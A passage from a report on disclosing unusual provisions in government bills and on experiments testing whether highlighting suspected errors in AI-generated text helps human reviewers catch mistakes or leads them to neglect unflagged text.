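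A department that answered "no" didn't have to add anything, so a reader couldn't tell whether it had considered the question carefully. The Treasury required no formal independent check of the statements and left quality control to the departments.

The statements also relied on the department knowing its own bill. The Treasury described them as a record of what the department knew from developing the legislation. An official who receives a new penalty in an AI draft may not know that it is new, as an official who invented it would. A reason the model supplies afterwards isn't evidence of why anyone wanted the penalty.

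Eleven years after the statements began, the Ministry for Regulation judged in its *Interim Regulatory Impact Statement* (2024) that they had a "limited" ability to make the quality of regulation transparent, particularly to the general public. The ministry still preferred strengthening the system to adopting the proposed Regulatory Standards Bill. Its criticism was about how well people could find and understand the information. To measure how complete the statements are, someone would have to read a sample of bills independently and count the unusual provisions that the statements left out.

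The government cancelled the requirement on 1 July 2026, when Part 2 of the Regulatory Standards Act 2025 took effect, according to the Ministry for Regulation's *Disclosure statements for government legislation*. Ministers who introduce a bill must now publish a "consistency accountability statement", according to Seymour and Bishop's *Statutory Guidance Issued To Help Protect Kiwis’ Rights*. Before the Act passed, the law firm Russell McVeagh's *The Regulatory Standards Bill* described these statements as assessing legislation against a set of principles. This is a different test from novelty, because a provision can satisfy every principle without having any precedent, or breach several despite being common.

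The UK's requirement is narrower but more demanding. For each government bill, the department must send the Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee a memorandum identifying every power to make delegated legislation. Under the guidance in *Democracy Denied?*, the department must justify the full extent of each power and fully justify any "unusual or novel" delegation. It must also name any precedent and explain its relevance. The committee considers precedents but won't necessarily accept a power on precedent alone, and it gives less weight to those from before 1993, when it began work. The current version of the guidance is the committee's *Guidance to Departments* (2023).

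Officials don't first have to decide which powers are unusual, because the memorandum must list every one. A reader can compare the list with the bill and spot an omission. New Zealand's question 4.9 didn't allow this. The drawback is length. The memorandum for the Medicines and Medical Devices Bill ran to some 66 pages, yet the committee found that it "downplays the significant differences" between the existing law and the bill. The department had disclosed the powers but hadn't made clear how much they would change.

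By mid-March of the 2015–16 parliamentary session, the committee had criticised 17 memoranda. These were its own judgements on individual bills, so they show that poor memoranda were common enough to worry it, but they don't give a rate of missed powers. The Immigration Law Practitioners' Association (ILPA, 2014) had earlier proposed something closer to a proper audit, which would take a random sample of memoranda and check whether the regulations ministers later made were the ones the memoranda had led Parliament to expect.

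Having to write the list may lead officials to improve the bill before anyone reads it. Richard Heaton, then the government's chief legislative drafter, said that before the committee existed, officials would often ask for a broad power at the end of a bill because it was convenient. He said they thought more carefully once they knew they would have to explain each power. The committee agrees that this effect exists but says nobody can measure it. An AI drafting system would not be restrained in the same way, so a novelty flag could improve its drafts only through the flag's effect on human readers.

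### The US House's comparison of bills with current law

The US House of Representatives takes a more mechanical approach. Under its Ramseyer rule, which dates from 1929, a committee that sends a bill to the full House must show in its report how the bill would change existing law. In 2017 the House added clause 12 of Rule XXI. According to a presentation by Kirsten Gullickson of the House Clerk's office, this clause requires a comparison of the bill with current law and a comparison between versions of the bill.

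The House now produces these documents with software called the Comparative Print Suite. According to the House Clerk's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory*, the software uses natural language processing to identify the amendments in a bill, retrieves the affected provisions from a collection of current law, and applies the amendments in the right place. A staff member can then read the law as it would stand if the bill passed.

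Software that compares a bill with the Act it amends doesn't depend on an official admitting that a provision is unusual. If it works correctly, it shows a change from "may" to "must" even when the drafter thinks the change trivial. But it also shows spelling corrections, so the reader has to decide which changes matter. A provision that creates new law without amending an Act has no older text to compare it with, although such provisions may be the most novel in the bill.

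The software can also fail to work out what an amendment does. First Branch Forecast's *No Longer Scraping By* quotes Lee, a developer who worked on the project, as recalling that it asked users to verify changes it couldn't compute. Lee added that 100 per cent accuracy is impossible with AI systems. Without such a warning, a reader might take an incomplete comparison as proof that nothing else had changed. The warning doesn't help when the software misinterprets an amendment and the error goes undetected.

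### How well do AI tools find non-standard clauses?

There is little public evidence on this question for contracts or bills, even from 2025 and 2026. Accounts of the House software describe its features, updates and training. For example, *Comparative Print Suite* (Office of the Clerk, U.S. House of Representatives, 2024) counted 417 House staff in its figures on support and training. That indicates some demand for the software, but not how many amendments it misses or applies wrongly.

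Good results on easier tasks are weak evidence that a tool can flag unusual provisions. A tool that always finds the liability clause in a contract may still fail to flag that the clause protects only one side. Accuracy on one company's contracts is also a poor guide to accuracy on bills, which have no single template and often amend other laws.

An office could run its own test of a tool by planting changes in documents it has already approved. Suppose lawyers plant 100 changes: 20 added clauses, 40 altered words and 40 deletions. The tool finds 18 of the additions, 30 of the alterations and 12 of the deletions. Its overall recall is 60 per cent, but it misses 70 per cent of the deletions, so the office should report each type separately. If it also flags 90 harmless differences, its precision is 60 out of 150, or 40 per cent. Real drafts may be harder, since lawyers planting changes tend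 to think of the obvious ones. Lawyers may also disagree about what counts as unusual, so more than one should mark the tool's answers.

For novelty flags, the test should count a flag as correct if it marks a real departure from the older text, whether or not the approver keeps the provision. In the 2019–21 session, for example, the government accepted only about 30 per cent of the Lords committee's recommendations, according to the same UK Parliament report. Ministers kept many of the powers the committee had questioned, but the committee could still have been right to point them out.

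## Do reviewers find more of the errors that are flagged?

Reviewers usually find more errors when the flags are accurate and the flagged passages are easy to check. Flags on harmless text don't help. If people can't check a flagged passage, they may become more doubtful of right answers as well as wrong ones.

The main evidence comes from four experiments, in which business researchers revised company summaries, online workers compared cars, programmers repaired code, and members of the public answered reasoning and estimation questions. Only the business researchers edited prose.

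### Errors and omissions in business summaries

Accenture and MIT ran the experiment on company summaries with 140 of Accenture's research staff, according to *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* (Chakraborty, 2024). The design and most of the results reported here come from MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*. Each participant had 70 hours to submit two executive summaries of company profiles. They received ChatGPT text for both, along with the prompts used to generate it. They could use as much of the text as they liked and consult any source.

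The researchers told participants that the coloured highlights came from a tool Accenture might develop. Orange marked statements that might be untrue. Blue text below the draft listed material from the prompt that ChatGPT had left out. Purple marked terms that matched the prompt, Accenture's databases or public sources, and so were probably correct. One group saw all three colours, another saw only orange and blue, and a control group saw no highlights.

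| | No highlights | Errors and omissions only | All three colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions detected | 17% | 54% | 48% |
| Extra time on first summary | – | Not significant | 43% |
| Extra time on second summary | – | Not significant | 61% |

The result for omissions is the clearest. People who saw the blue list found about three times as many omissions as people who didn't, which supports putting missing provisions in a separate list. But they still missed about half of the omissions. Some may have noticed a missing point and reasonably decided that it didn't belong in a short summary.

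The control group missed 31 per cent more errors than the groups with highlights in the first summary, and 10 per cent more in the second. These figures don't give the detection rates, which makes them hard to interpret. If people with highlights missed 10 errors in 100 in the first summary, the control group missed about 13, so the detection rates were 90 per cent with highlights and about 87 per cent without. If people with highlights missed 60, the control group missed about 79, and the rates were 40 and about 21 per cent, which would be a far stronger argument for flags.

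It is also unclear why the benefit was smaller in the second summary. Its errors might have been easier to spot, or the control group might have learned from the first summary to look for errors.

Highlighting the probably correct text in purple seems to have been a poor use of time. The group with all three colours took much longer than the control group, but found no more omissions than the group with two. The two-colour group also took longer than the control group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment could still have missed a moderate slowdown, because each summary normally took an hour or two without AI and there were probably fewer than 50 people in each group.

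Both people and algorithms chose what to highlight, so the results suggest what good flags can do, and an automatic system might do worse. The published accounts come from the organisations that ran the experiment (Chakraborty is Accenture's chief responsible AI officer), and they give no margins of error.

The final summaries were 60 to 80 per cent identical to ChatGPT's text by an automatic measure of similarity, MIT Sloan Management Review reports. Participants in all three groups also gave almost the same answer when asked whether they had become more aware of the types of error to look for. Renée Gosline, who led MIT's side of the research, sees this as a sign of overconfidence, according to Stackpole in *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*. Another possibility is that the highlights helped people fix particular errors without teaching them to find others,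 in which case people would lose the benefit once the highlights were removed.

### Acting on a flag

A reviewer who notices a flag still has to act on it. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) recorded what people did after seeing a flag. They asked 120 online workers to choose the better car for a delivery business from each of several pairs, where the better car had more cargo space for its length. Participants looked up the measurements with a search tool built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model.

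One group saw plain answers. A second saw red highlights on measurements to which the model had given a probability of 50 per cent or less. A third saw the same red highlights, plus green ones on the other measurements. The tool mostly gave correct figures for the first two pairs of cars, and all three groups did well. For the third pair, the first answer was often wrong:

| Group | Chose the right car in the third pair |
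|---|---|
| No highlights | 26% |
| Red only | 53% |
| Red and green | 58% |

Both groups with highlights did significantly better than the group without them. Most of the improvement came from people who saw a red figure and asked the tool again. Among people without highlights, 19 asked for the whole comparison in one question for each of the second and third pairs. Only 2 of them asked a useful follow-up question, although all 19 ended up with the wrong car in the third pair. Among people with highlights who began the same way, 5 of 24 followed up on the second pair, where the answer was usually right, and 15 of 31 followed up on the third.

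People could have noticed that the answers were wrong without any colour highlighting. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, explains that the tool gave a very small cargo space for a large car because it reported the space with the rear seats up. People without highlights seldom questioned the figure. The red highlight seems to have led some people to check a number that already looked odd.

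The design favoured flags in two ways. The researchers had secretly given the model the correct measurements for every question except the first one about the third pair, so the wrong figure was likely to have a low probability and therefore a red highlight. Anyone who asked again could also get the right figure from the same tool. But a reviewer who asks a chatbot to confirm a false citation may get the same citation again.

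Even with these advantages, more than 40 per cent of the people with highlights chose the wrong car. In a separate experiment by the same researchers, 93 per cent of people using an ordinary search engine got a similar comparison right. The experiments differed in other ways, so their results are only loosely comparable, but they suggest that looking at a source can work better than asking a model again.

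### Flags in the wrong places

The position of the highlights made a large difference in an experiment with 30 programmers (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, 2023). Each programmer had up to 10 minutes to repair each of three pieces of faulty code from Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model. One piece had no highlights, one had highlights on tokens to which Codex had given a low probability, and one had them on tokens that programmers were likely to change.

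To find the likely changes, the researchers first had nine other programmers repair the same code, with six repairing each piece. They highlighted a token if at least four of the six had changed it. Both methods highlighted about the same amount of code (203 and 205 characters across the three tasks), so a difference in quantity can't explain the results.

| Average result | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Likely edits |
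|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken, in minutes | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Ran out of time | 70% | 70% | 44% |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added to the code | 149 | 122 | 92 |

Programmers worked significantly faster when highlights marked the code most likely to be edited than when highlights marked the code the model had given a low probability. They were also faster than with no highlights, but that difference was not quite significant. With likely edits highlighted, programmers added significantly fewer characters than with no highlights, which suggests that their repairs were more targeted. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance, but an experiment with only 30 people could easily miss a real improvement in accuracy.

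The low-probability highlights often marked good code. One programmer ignored them, recalling that there were so many that they were "noise". In one task, they marked the word "def", which correctly began a function, but not the function's name, which Codex had written as "is_ugly" when the instructions required "isUgly". Token probability has the same weakness in prose.

Highlighting had much more effect on programmers' changes when it marked likely edits than when it marked low-probability tokens. Programmers changed or removed about 65 per cent of the tokens highlighted as likely edits, compared with about 47 per cent of the same tokens when they were not highlighted. For low-probability tokens, the figures were 26 per cent with highlighting and 23 per cent without.

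The likely-edit highlights were close to a best case, as Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge, because they came from people who had already repaired the same code. Nobody has corrected a new briefing before its first reviewer sees it. A system could learn from corrections to older briefings, but it would have no examples of the kinds of error that reviewers never notice.

Programmers could also run tests to see whether a repair worked, but a person editing a briefing has no check that quick. Finding a doubtful sentence sooner may save the editor little time compared with the time it takes to check it.

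### Errors that had no flag

One of the coding tasks contained an error that neither kind of highlight could mark, because the error was missing code. The task, called "Base 7", was to convert a number into a notation that uses only the digits 0 to 6. Codex's code added an unwanted "0" to every result, and the likely-edit highlight marked only that "0". Deleting it was enough to pass all the tests, but the code still lacked the lines needed to handle a special case that the tests didn't cover.

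Three of the nine programmers with likely-edit highlights (33 per cent) submitted code with this fault, as did three of the ten with low-probability highlights (30 per cent) and two of the eleven without highlights (18 per cent). One person acting differently would change any of these rates by about 10 percentage points, so they don't show that highlights made the omission harder to notice.

Programmers who left the fault in their code submitted it after an average of 6.8 minutes with likely-edit highlights, 9.1 with low-probability highlights and 7.5 without highlights. Those with likely-edit highlights may have fixed the marked error, seen the tests pass and stopped looking. Vasconcelos and colleagues raise the possibility of overreliance but call the analysis inconclusive.

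Several programmers said in interviews that they assumed code without highlights was correct. One said, "I'll just assume it thinks it's fine if it's not highlighted."

With likely-edit highlights, programmers left about 87 per cent of the unhighlighted tokens unchanged. Without any highlights, they left about 79 per cent of all tokens unchanged. The two figures describe different code, because the 79 per cent includes the tokens most in need of repair, which the highlights would have marked. The gap between them therefore doesn't show that programmers neglected the unflagged code.

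The published averages imply that likely-edit highlights covered about 23 per cent of the tokens. If the same tokens also made up 23 per cent of the code without highlights, programmers left about 87 per cent of the other tokens unchanged both with and without highlights. By this rough estimate, highlights did not reduce editing elsewhere. However, edit counts are an imperfect measure of attention, because someone can read a line carefully and decide to keep it.

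The Accenture and MIT experiment could have provided better evidence, because the researchers deliberately planted some errors without highlights to test participants' attention. But their article gives no separate result for these errors and doesn't make clear whether the figures of 31 and 10 per cent include them. If the figures describe only the planted errors, highlights made people more careful with unflagged text. If they cover every error, people could have found more of the highlighted errors but fewer of the rest.

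Suppose a tool highlights 10 of the 14 errors in a draft. Without highlights, a reviewer misses 6 of those 10 and 2 of the other 4. With highlights, the reviewer misses 3 of the 10 and 3 of the other 4. The total missed falls from 8 to 6, so the reviewer misses 33 per cent more errors without highlights than with them. That resembles the published result for the first summary, even though the reviewer missed more of the unflagged errors with highlights. A single total therefore can't rule out that this happened at Accenture, though the example isn't evidence that it did.

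### Doubt about correct answers

A flag can lead a reviewer to delete something true. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured both the benefit and the harm of making people doubtful. They recruited 400 people online and analysed the answers of 397. Each person answered two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars.

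Participants answered each question alone, read advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and then answered again. The researchers gave correct and incorrect advice on the logic questions equally often. One group saw plain advice, and a second saw advice with the model's less probable tokens highlighted in red or pink. A third saw plain advice with a one-sentence reminder to verify it, and a fourth had to work out the recommended answer from the model's reasoning.

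The table shows what people did on the logic questions when the advice differed from their first answer.

| Response to advice | Plain | Highlights | Reminder to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not follow wrong advice | 44% | 62% | 56% |
| Followed correct advice | 66% | 52% | 71% |

Highlights significantly reduced the share of people who followed wrong advice, from 56 to 38 per cent. People with highlights also followed correct advice 14 percentage points less often, but this difference could be due to chance.

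If the fall is real, it cancels most of the benefit. Suppose people receive 100 pieces of correct advice and 100 pieces of wrong advice, all of which conflict with their first answers. With plain advice, they would make the right decision about 66 of the correct pieces and 44 of the wrong ones, or 110 in total. With highlights, they would make the right decision about 52 of the correct pieces and 62 of the wrong ones, or 114 in total.

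The comparison would favor plain advice if the model were usually right. If 160 of the 200 pieces of advice were correct, the same rates would give about 123 right decisions with plain advice and 108 with highlights. This assumes that people would react the same way to a more accurate model, which Bo and colleagues did not test. Still, it shows why reducing overreliance is not enough to prove that flags improve decisions.

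Neither highlights nor any of the other changes to the advice significantly improved the accuracy of the final answers. But the reminder to verify significantly improved the ratio of following correct advice to following wrong advice, from 1.17 to 1.62. Highlights raised it to 1.35, which could be chance. The reminder was the same on every question, so it contained no information about which answers were wrong. Its success on this task is a reason to compare flags with a simple warning as well as with no warning.

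The results for the jar estimates were more mixed, because people could move part of the way towards the model's number. When the advice was better than their own guess, 47 per cent of people with plain advice adopted it almost completely, compared with 30 per cent of people with highlights, a significant difference. If any move towards the advice counts as following it, the figures were 91 and 93 per cent. Highlights seem to have made people hold back from fully accepting good advice, without making them ignore it. Highlights did not significantly reduce reliance on bad estimates.

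Highlights may have worked better in the car experiment because people there could ask again and get a correct answer. Bo and colleagues asked participants not to use outside sources, and participants couldn't ask the model further questions. A red mark could make them doubt the advice but couldn't lead them to evidence showing whether it was right.

The two experiments also used token probability differently. Spatharioti and colleagues coloured only measurements, where a low probability may well mean the model is unsure of the fact. Bo and colleagues highlighted improbable tokens throughout the model's explanation, including choices of wording. Either difference could explain the weaker result, but the tasks differed in too many other ways to tell which one did.

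People with highlights also spent longer on the advice and rated it as less accurate and less helpful than people with plain advice did. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more after a wrong decision about whether to trust the model than after a right one. A reviewer who has looked at the flags and approved the draft may feel more certain than the checking justifies.

### Experiments with newer models

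All four experiments used models that have since been superseded. The Codex answers date from June 2022. Spatharioti and colleagues chose GPT-3 in 2023, when it was already old, because it provided token probabilities and the newer GPT-3.5 did not.

The findings about reviewers may hold for longer than the findings about models. If a red mark prompts a reviewer to check a reliable source, it hardly matters which model wrote the sentence. But flags based on a model's own uncertainty may catch a smaller share of a newer model's errors, because most of those errors are stated without a hedge.

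Researchers have recently studied somewhat different questions. Villavicencio and colleagues found in 2026 that marking uncertain words did not significantly reduce how often people opened links or searched the web, but they used GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024. Also in 2026, Mei and colleagues gave 18 regular users of language models a task close to a reviewer's job. Participants had to turn a long AI answer into a more reliable version for someone else to use, and could check only a limited number of its statements. The researchers compared their U-Lens tool with simpler confidence cues, so the experiment can show which works better, but not whether either is better than an unmarked draft.

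## Do reviewers look less carefully at text that is not flagged?

Some reviewers probably do, but there is little direct evidence. In an experiment published in 2005, skilled writers who used a spelling and grammar checker left about twice as many unmarked errors in a letter as skilled writers who worked without it. A later experiment with professional translators gave opposite results in two languages.

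A clean test would count how many of the errors missed by the flags reviewers find in a flagged draft, and how many of the same errors they find when the draft has no flags. Accenture and MIT planted errors that would have allowed this comparison, but published no separate result for them.

The translation and spell-checker experiments come closest to that test and provide direct evidence about people correcting a text. Studies of textbooks, news headlines and quizzes offer only analogies, because their participants were not correcting a draft. Research on code review falls somewhere in between.

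### Translators' edits inside and outside the highlights

Sarti and colleagues worked with 42 professional translators. Of these, 24 did the main editing, half into Italian and half into Dutch. They corrected machine translations of 51 biomedical abstracts and social media posts. Another six had corrected the same texts beforehand to show where the errors were, and the remaining 12 judged the results.

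In each language, three translators saw no highlights. Three others saw the best available highlights, which marked passages that at least two of the three earlier translators had changed. Another three saw highlights based on the translation model's own uncertainty, and the last three saw highlights from a detector trained on human judgements of errors.

The researchers published the share of highlighted characters that translators edited, and a likelihood ratio, which is that share divided by the share edited elsewhere. The edit rate outside the highlights follows from these two numbers:

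> edit rate outside highlights = edit rate inside highlights ÷ likelihood ratio

Dutch translators with the best highlights edited 26 per cent of the highlighted characters. That was 4.33 times the rate for the other characters, so they edited about 6 per cent of those. The researchers then laid the same highlights over the work of translators who had never seen them. Those translators had edited 28 per cent of the characters inside the highlights, 2.55 times the rate outside, which was therefore about 11 per cent.

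The same calculation for every group gives these edit rates:

| Language and type of highlight | Inside, highlights shown | Inside, not shown | Outside, highlights shown | Outside, not shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch, best available | 26% | 28% | 6% | 11% |
| Dutch, model uncertainty | 20% | 22% | 8% | 12% |
| Dutch, trained detector | 24% | 28% | 7% | 12% |
| Italian, best available | 37% | 18% | 8% | 3% |
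| Italian, model uncertainty | 25% | 11% | 11% | 4% |
| Italian, trained detector | 28% | 14% | 14% | 4% |

The Dutch translators seem to have neglected unflagged text. Those who saw highlights edited less outside them and no more inside them, so they didn't shift their effort to the flagged passages. The Italian figures show the opposite. Highlights seem to have made the Italian translators more willing to change any text, flagged or not.

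Sarti and colleagues report that this difference between the languages was consistent across translators, and suggest that culture may play a part. Their breakdown by working speed suggests a simpler possible explanation for the Dutch result. Each group had one fast, one average and one slow translator, so one person can change the group's average a lot. The table below gives edit rates outside the highlights in the Dutch social media posts, with all three types of highlight pooled.

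| Dutch translators | Speed group as a whole | The one translator without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 4% | 4% |
| Average | 15% | 29% |
| Slow | 15% | 14% |

The biomedical abstracts show a similar pattern, with a clear fall only among the average-speed translators. One heavy editor in the comparison group may therefore account for most of the apparent neglect in Dutch. The Italian increase is better supported because it appears at all three speeds.

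Some of the missing edits outside the highlights may have been unnecessary rewordings. With the best highlights, Dutch editing outside the highlights fell from 15 to 7 per cent in the social media posts, but only from 8 to 5 per cent in the biomedical abstracts. Style errors were more common in the posts, and accuracy errors were more common in the abstracts.

An edit isn't the same as a correction, and the judges' counts show how far apart the two can be. They marked the errors that remained in a sample of 148 passages:

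| Major errors remaining | Italian | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 55 | 39 |
| Edited without highlights | 19 | 24 |
| Best available highlights | 6 | 32 |
| Model uncertainty | 42 | 18 |
| Trained detector | 28 | 30 |

Italian translators with either type of automatic highlight edited more than twice as much text as those without highlights, but left more major errors. Dutch translators with uncertainty highlights edited less outside the highlights than the comparison group and left fewer major errors. The edit rate outside highlights is therefore a poor measure of how carefully someone reads. The error counts don't separate highlighted errors from the rest, and each group had three translators, so the differences between groups may reflect differences between individual translators.

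### Planted errors that had no highlight

Planted errors give a better test, because everybody agrees they are wrong. Sarti and colleagues put 13 critical errors into the translations. One changed "no significant differences" between diagnoses to "significant differences", and another swapped one enzyme's name for another's. Translators without highlights edited 44 per cent of the planted errors, and those with them edited 60 to 63 per cent.

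The uncertainty highlights covered all 13 errors in both languages, while the best available highlights covered 65 per cent and the trained detector 62 per cent. If translators had ignored errors without a highlight, the group with uncertainty highlights should have done much better than the other two, but it did about the same. This is weak evidence that translators did not neglect unhighlighted text. It could also mean that they took the uncertainty highlights less seriously.

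Only three of the planted errors went unmarked by a given type of highlight in both languages. One was a wrong acronym that appeared twice in the same passage. Neither the best highlights nor the detector marked the first appearance, but each marked the second in one language. In every group, translators edited the two appearances equally often, so a highlight on one probably led people to fix both.

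The trained detector missed the other two errors. One was a piece of added text, which all six translators who worked without highlights (three in each language) edited, compared with three of the six who had the detector's highlights. The other was a different wrong acronym, which one of the six without highlights edited, compared with two of the six with them. The first result is consistent with translators looking less carefully at text that isn't flagged, and the second is in the opposite direction, but two errors and 12 people are too few to settle the question.

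Translators also left highlighted errors uncorrected. The uncertainty highlights marked the missing "no" in both languages, but only two of the six translators who saw the highlights changed the passage, compared with three of the six who did not.

Most translators said afterwards that the highlights had not influenced their editing. Some said that after noticing errors the highlights had missed, they ended up "disregarding the highlights to focus on checking each sentence". Obvious misses may therefore lead reviewers to read unflagged text more carefully, but those reviewers also lose whatever help the flags could give. If the missed errors are hard to spot, reviewers have no such reason to distrust the flags.

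### Skilled writers and the spell-checker

The clearest sign that people neglect unflagged text comes from an older kind of flag, the coloured line that a word processor draws under a suspected error. Dennis Galletta and his colleagues asked 65 students to correct a business letter in Microsoft Word, with the spelling and grammar checker on for 37 of them and off for the other 28. The researchers used university admission test scores to divide the students into stronger and weaker writers.

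The software marked five of the letter's ten errors and wrongly marked five correct passages. One of the errors it missed was "role-out", which should have been "roll-out".

| Part of the letter | What happened with the software on |
|---|---|
| Errors the software marked | Both groups corrected more, and weaker writers caught up with stronger ones |
| Errors the software missed | Stronger writers left about twice as many and fell to the level of weaker writers |
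| Correct passages the software marked | Both groups did much worse, often spoiling text that had been right |

The result for the errors the software missed is close to the comparison needed for annotated drafts, because the same errors appeared in the same letter with and without marks elsewhere. Government Technology reported figures for 33 undergraduates, apparently the undergraduate half of the experiment. Students with higher verbal scores averaged 5 errors without the software and 16 with it, while students with lower scores averaged 12.3 and 17. The averages with the software exceed the 15 planted items, so these totals must include something else, and they don't show how many unmarked errors each group left.

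The researchers thought the stronger writers had relied on the software too much and stopped looking for errors. Gadala, Strigini and Ayton (2021) offer another explanation in *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools*. A strong writer notices something odd about a difficult word, hesitates, and then leaves it alone because the software hasn't underlined it. A weaker writer never notices the word, so the missing underline does no harm. Gadala and colleagues point to a similar pattern among radiologists reading breast X-rays with computer prompts.

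The two explanations call for different remedies. If reviewers stop reading unflagged text, an office needs to make them read it. If they read it but dismiss their doubts because it has no flag, as a reviewer might with the van-traffic inference in the drone briefing, more reading won't help much. They need to know what the system checked.

Gadala and colleagues asked 47 people to correct passages with a simulated spell-checker that marked words in red, and told them it could miss mistakes and mark correct words. On the easier passages, people with higher ability made 30 per cent fewer errors when the tool was set to mark more words. So skilled readers can benefit from extra flags, at least on easy material. But the researchers counted missed errors and wrongly changed words together, so the figure doesn't show how well people caught the errors the tool left unmarked.

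An attentive reader might spot "role-out" in a business letter, but nobody can tell that a parcel figure in a briefing is false just by reading it. The reviewer has to decide whether to spend ten minutes looking it up, and could easily decide not to because it isn't flagged. But many reviewers wouldn't have looked it up in a draft without any flags either, and in those cases flags elsewhere do no harm. The spell-checker result doesn't show which case is more common.

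### What code reviewers pay attention to

Programmers who review each other's code now often receive comments from an AI tool first. Each comment works like a flag, pointing to a place that may need fixing. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes an experiment in which expert developers received reviews written by a language model. The reviews redirected the developers' attention and led them to find more minor issues, but did not increase the number of serious issues they found, save them time or make them more confident.

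This is evidence that flags can steer a professional's attention towards small problems. It isn't evidence that the developers missed more of the serious problems than they would have alone. An AI drafting tool could have the same effect if it finds badly formatted citations more easily than bad arguments, because the reviewer would spend the time on citations.

*Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) quotes a survey respondent who feared that reviewers would think "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it". This is one person's prediction about others, but it closely matches what several programmers in the experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues said about code without highlights. The developers using the bot marked 26.2 per cent of its comments as "Won't Fix" or "Closed", so they were not simply obeying it, but people can reject that many of a tool's warnings and still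 assume that the code it doesn't flag is fine.

Eye tracking can show where reviewers look more directly than edit counts can. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked the eyes of people reviewing code, some of which was labelled as written by a language model. One developer went back to a labelled segment late in the review, but went back to the beginning when reviewing a file without labels. If reviewers of annotated drafts behave like this, they may spend their second reading on the flagged passages, although one person's eye movements are very weak evidence.

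A label can also make reviewers look less carefully at the text it marks. Twelve participants (37.5 per cent) changed what they looked for in code labelled as AI-generated. Those who trusted AI more expected fewer logical errors, so they concentrated on readability and coding conventions. A test manager with six years' experience trusted AI code more than human code and paid it little attention unless there was time to spare. The label showed where the code came from, not whether it was doubtful, so a reviewer could read it as a recommendation. A flag such as "source not verified" is harder to read that way.

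### Textbooks with bad highlighting

Used textbooks often contain a previous owner's highlighting, which may mark the wrong sentences. To test whether this harms comprehension, researchers gave students passages with no highlighting, appropriate highlighting or inappropriate highlighting. Students with inappropriate highlighting understood less. They also judged their own understanding poorly, so they had little reason to reread the passage.

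An active task seems to help. In two experiments, each with 30 college students, the harm disappeared when students ran a finger along the text like a highlighter or did their own highlighting in blue. Gier, Kreiner and colleagues (2011), in *Using an Electronic Highlighter to Eliminate the Negative Effects*, applied the same idea to reading on a screen. The equivalent for reviewers would be to mark doubtful passages themselves rather than only reading the system's marks.

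Irrelevant highlights harm some readers more than others. *Do highlights affect comprehension?* (Dodson, Freund and Kopak, 2017) divided readers by cognitive style into "field-dependent" people, who usually rely on external cues to organise information, and "field-independent" people, who usually rely on their own. Irrelevant highlights significantly reduced comprehension only among the field-independent readers. This surprised Dodson and colleagues, because those readers should need external cues less.

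This result loosely resembles the spell-checker experiment, in which the people who needed the software least had the largest drop in catching unmarked errors. But cognitive style isn't the same as skill, so the two results may have different causes. At the least, an office shouldn't assume that its best reviewers are unaffected by badly placed flags.

These experiments are only loosely comparable to reviewing. Highlighting in a textbook marks a sentence as important, whereas a flag in a draft warns that it may be wrong. The students were also trying to understand and remember a passage they had no reason to distrust. The experiments show that misplaced marks can weaken a reader's understanding of a whole text, but they don't measure how many errors a reader would miss.

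### Headlines without a warning

Social media companies have tried putting warnings on false news stories. Fact-checkers can't examine every story, so many false ones carry no warning, and readers might take a missing warning as a sign that a story is true. Pennycook and colleagues called this the "implied truth effect" in 2020.

*Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (2021) reports that labels such as "disputed" or "false" made people less likely to believe or share the false stories that carried them, but more likely to believe or share false stories without a label. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) attributes this to people assuming that an unlabelled item has passed a fact check. *A Comparative Evaluation of Interventions Against Misinformation* (2022) also lists the effect as a risk of labelling only known misinformation.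 These two later papers cite the finding in surveys of earlier work rather than repeating the experiment. For drafts, the size and reliability of the effect matter more than the number of papers that mention it.

Some of the extra trust can be reasonable. In the biographies that Bouchard and colleagues tested, the higher-scoring half of the claims was much more accurate than the rest, so a reviewer would be right to trust that half more. But it would be a mistake to extend that trust to things the system never checked, such as the reasoning that connects the claims.

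Pennycook and colleagues also found that labelling some verified stories as "true" reduced the effect. Readers could then tell checked stories from unchecked ones. A draft could likewise mark passages as doubtful, checked or not checked. The extra marks might slow reviewers down, as the purple highlights seem to have done in the Accenture and MIT experiment, although those highlights didn't separate checked passages from unchecked ones.

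A reviewer's duty to check should make the effect weaker in drafts than in headlines, which people scroll past in seconds and seldom have to answer for believing. But a reviewer may also have good reason to think that the system read every line of the draft, whereas fact-checkers clearly cannot read the whole internet. That belief would make a missing flag more reassuring than a missing warning on a headline, which could make the effect stronger.

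### Distrust that spreads to unmarked material

Warnings can also make people trust unmarked material less. A general warning about misinformation, not tied to a particular story, reduces belief in true news as well as false news, according to *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?*. Warnings on specific stories worked better against false news than general ones did. In a draft, the equivalent of a general warning is a note at the top that the text may contain errors. It wouldn't make any passage look safer than another, but it could lead a reviewer to doubt correct statements.

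More surprisingly, *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (Collins, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that specific warnings made people more cautious even where there were no warnings. The researchers asked 100 people multiple-choice questions about US foreign policy, mathematics, computer science and biology. Participants could press a button to see a language model's answer. To discourage them from pressing it when they were likely to do better alone, the researchers added "friction", a small obstacle that makes someone stop and think.

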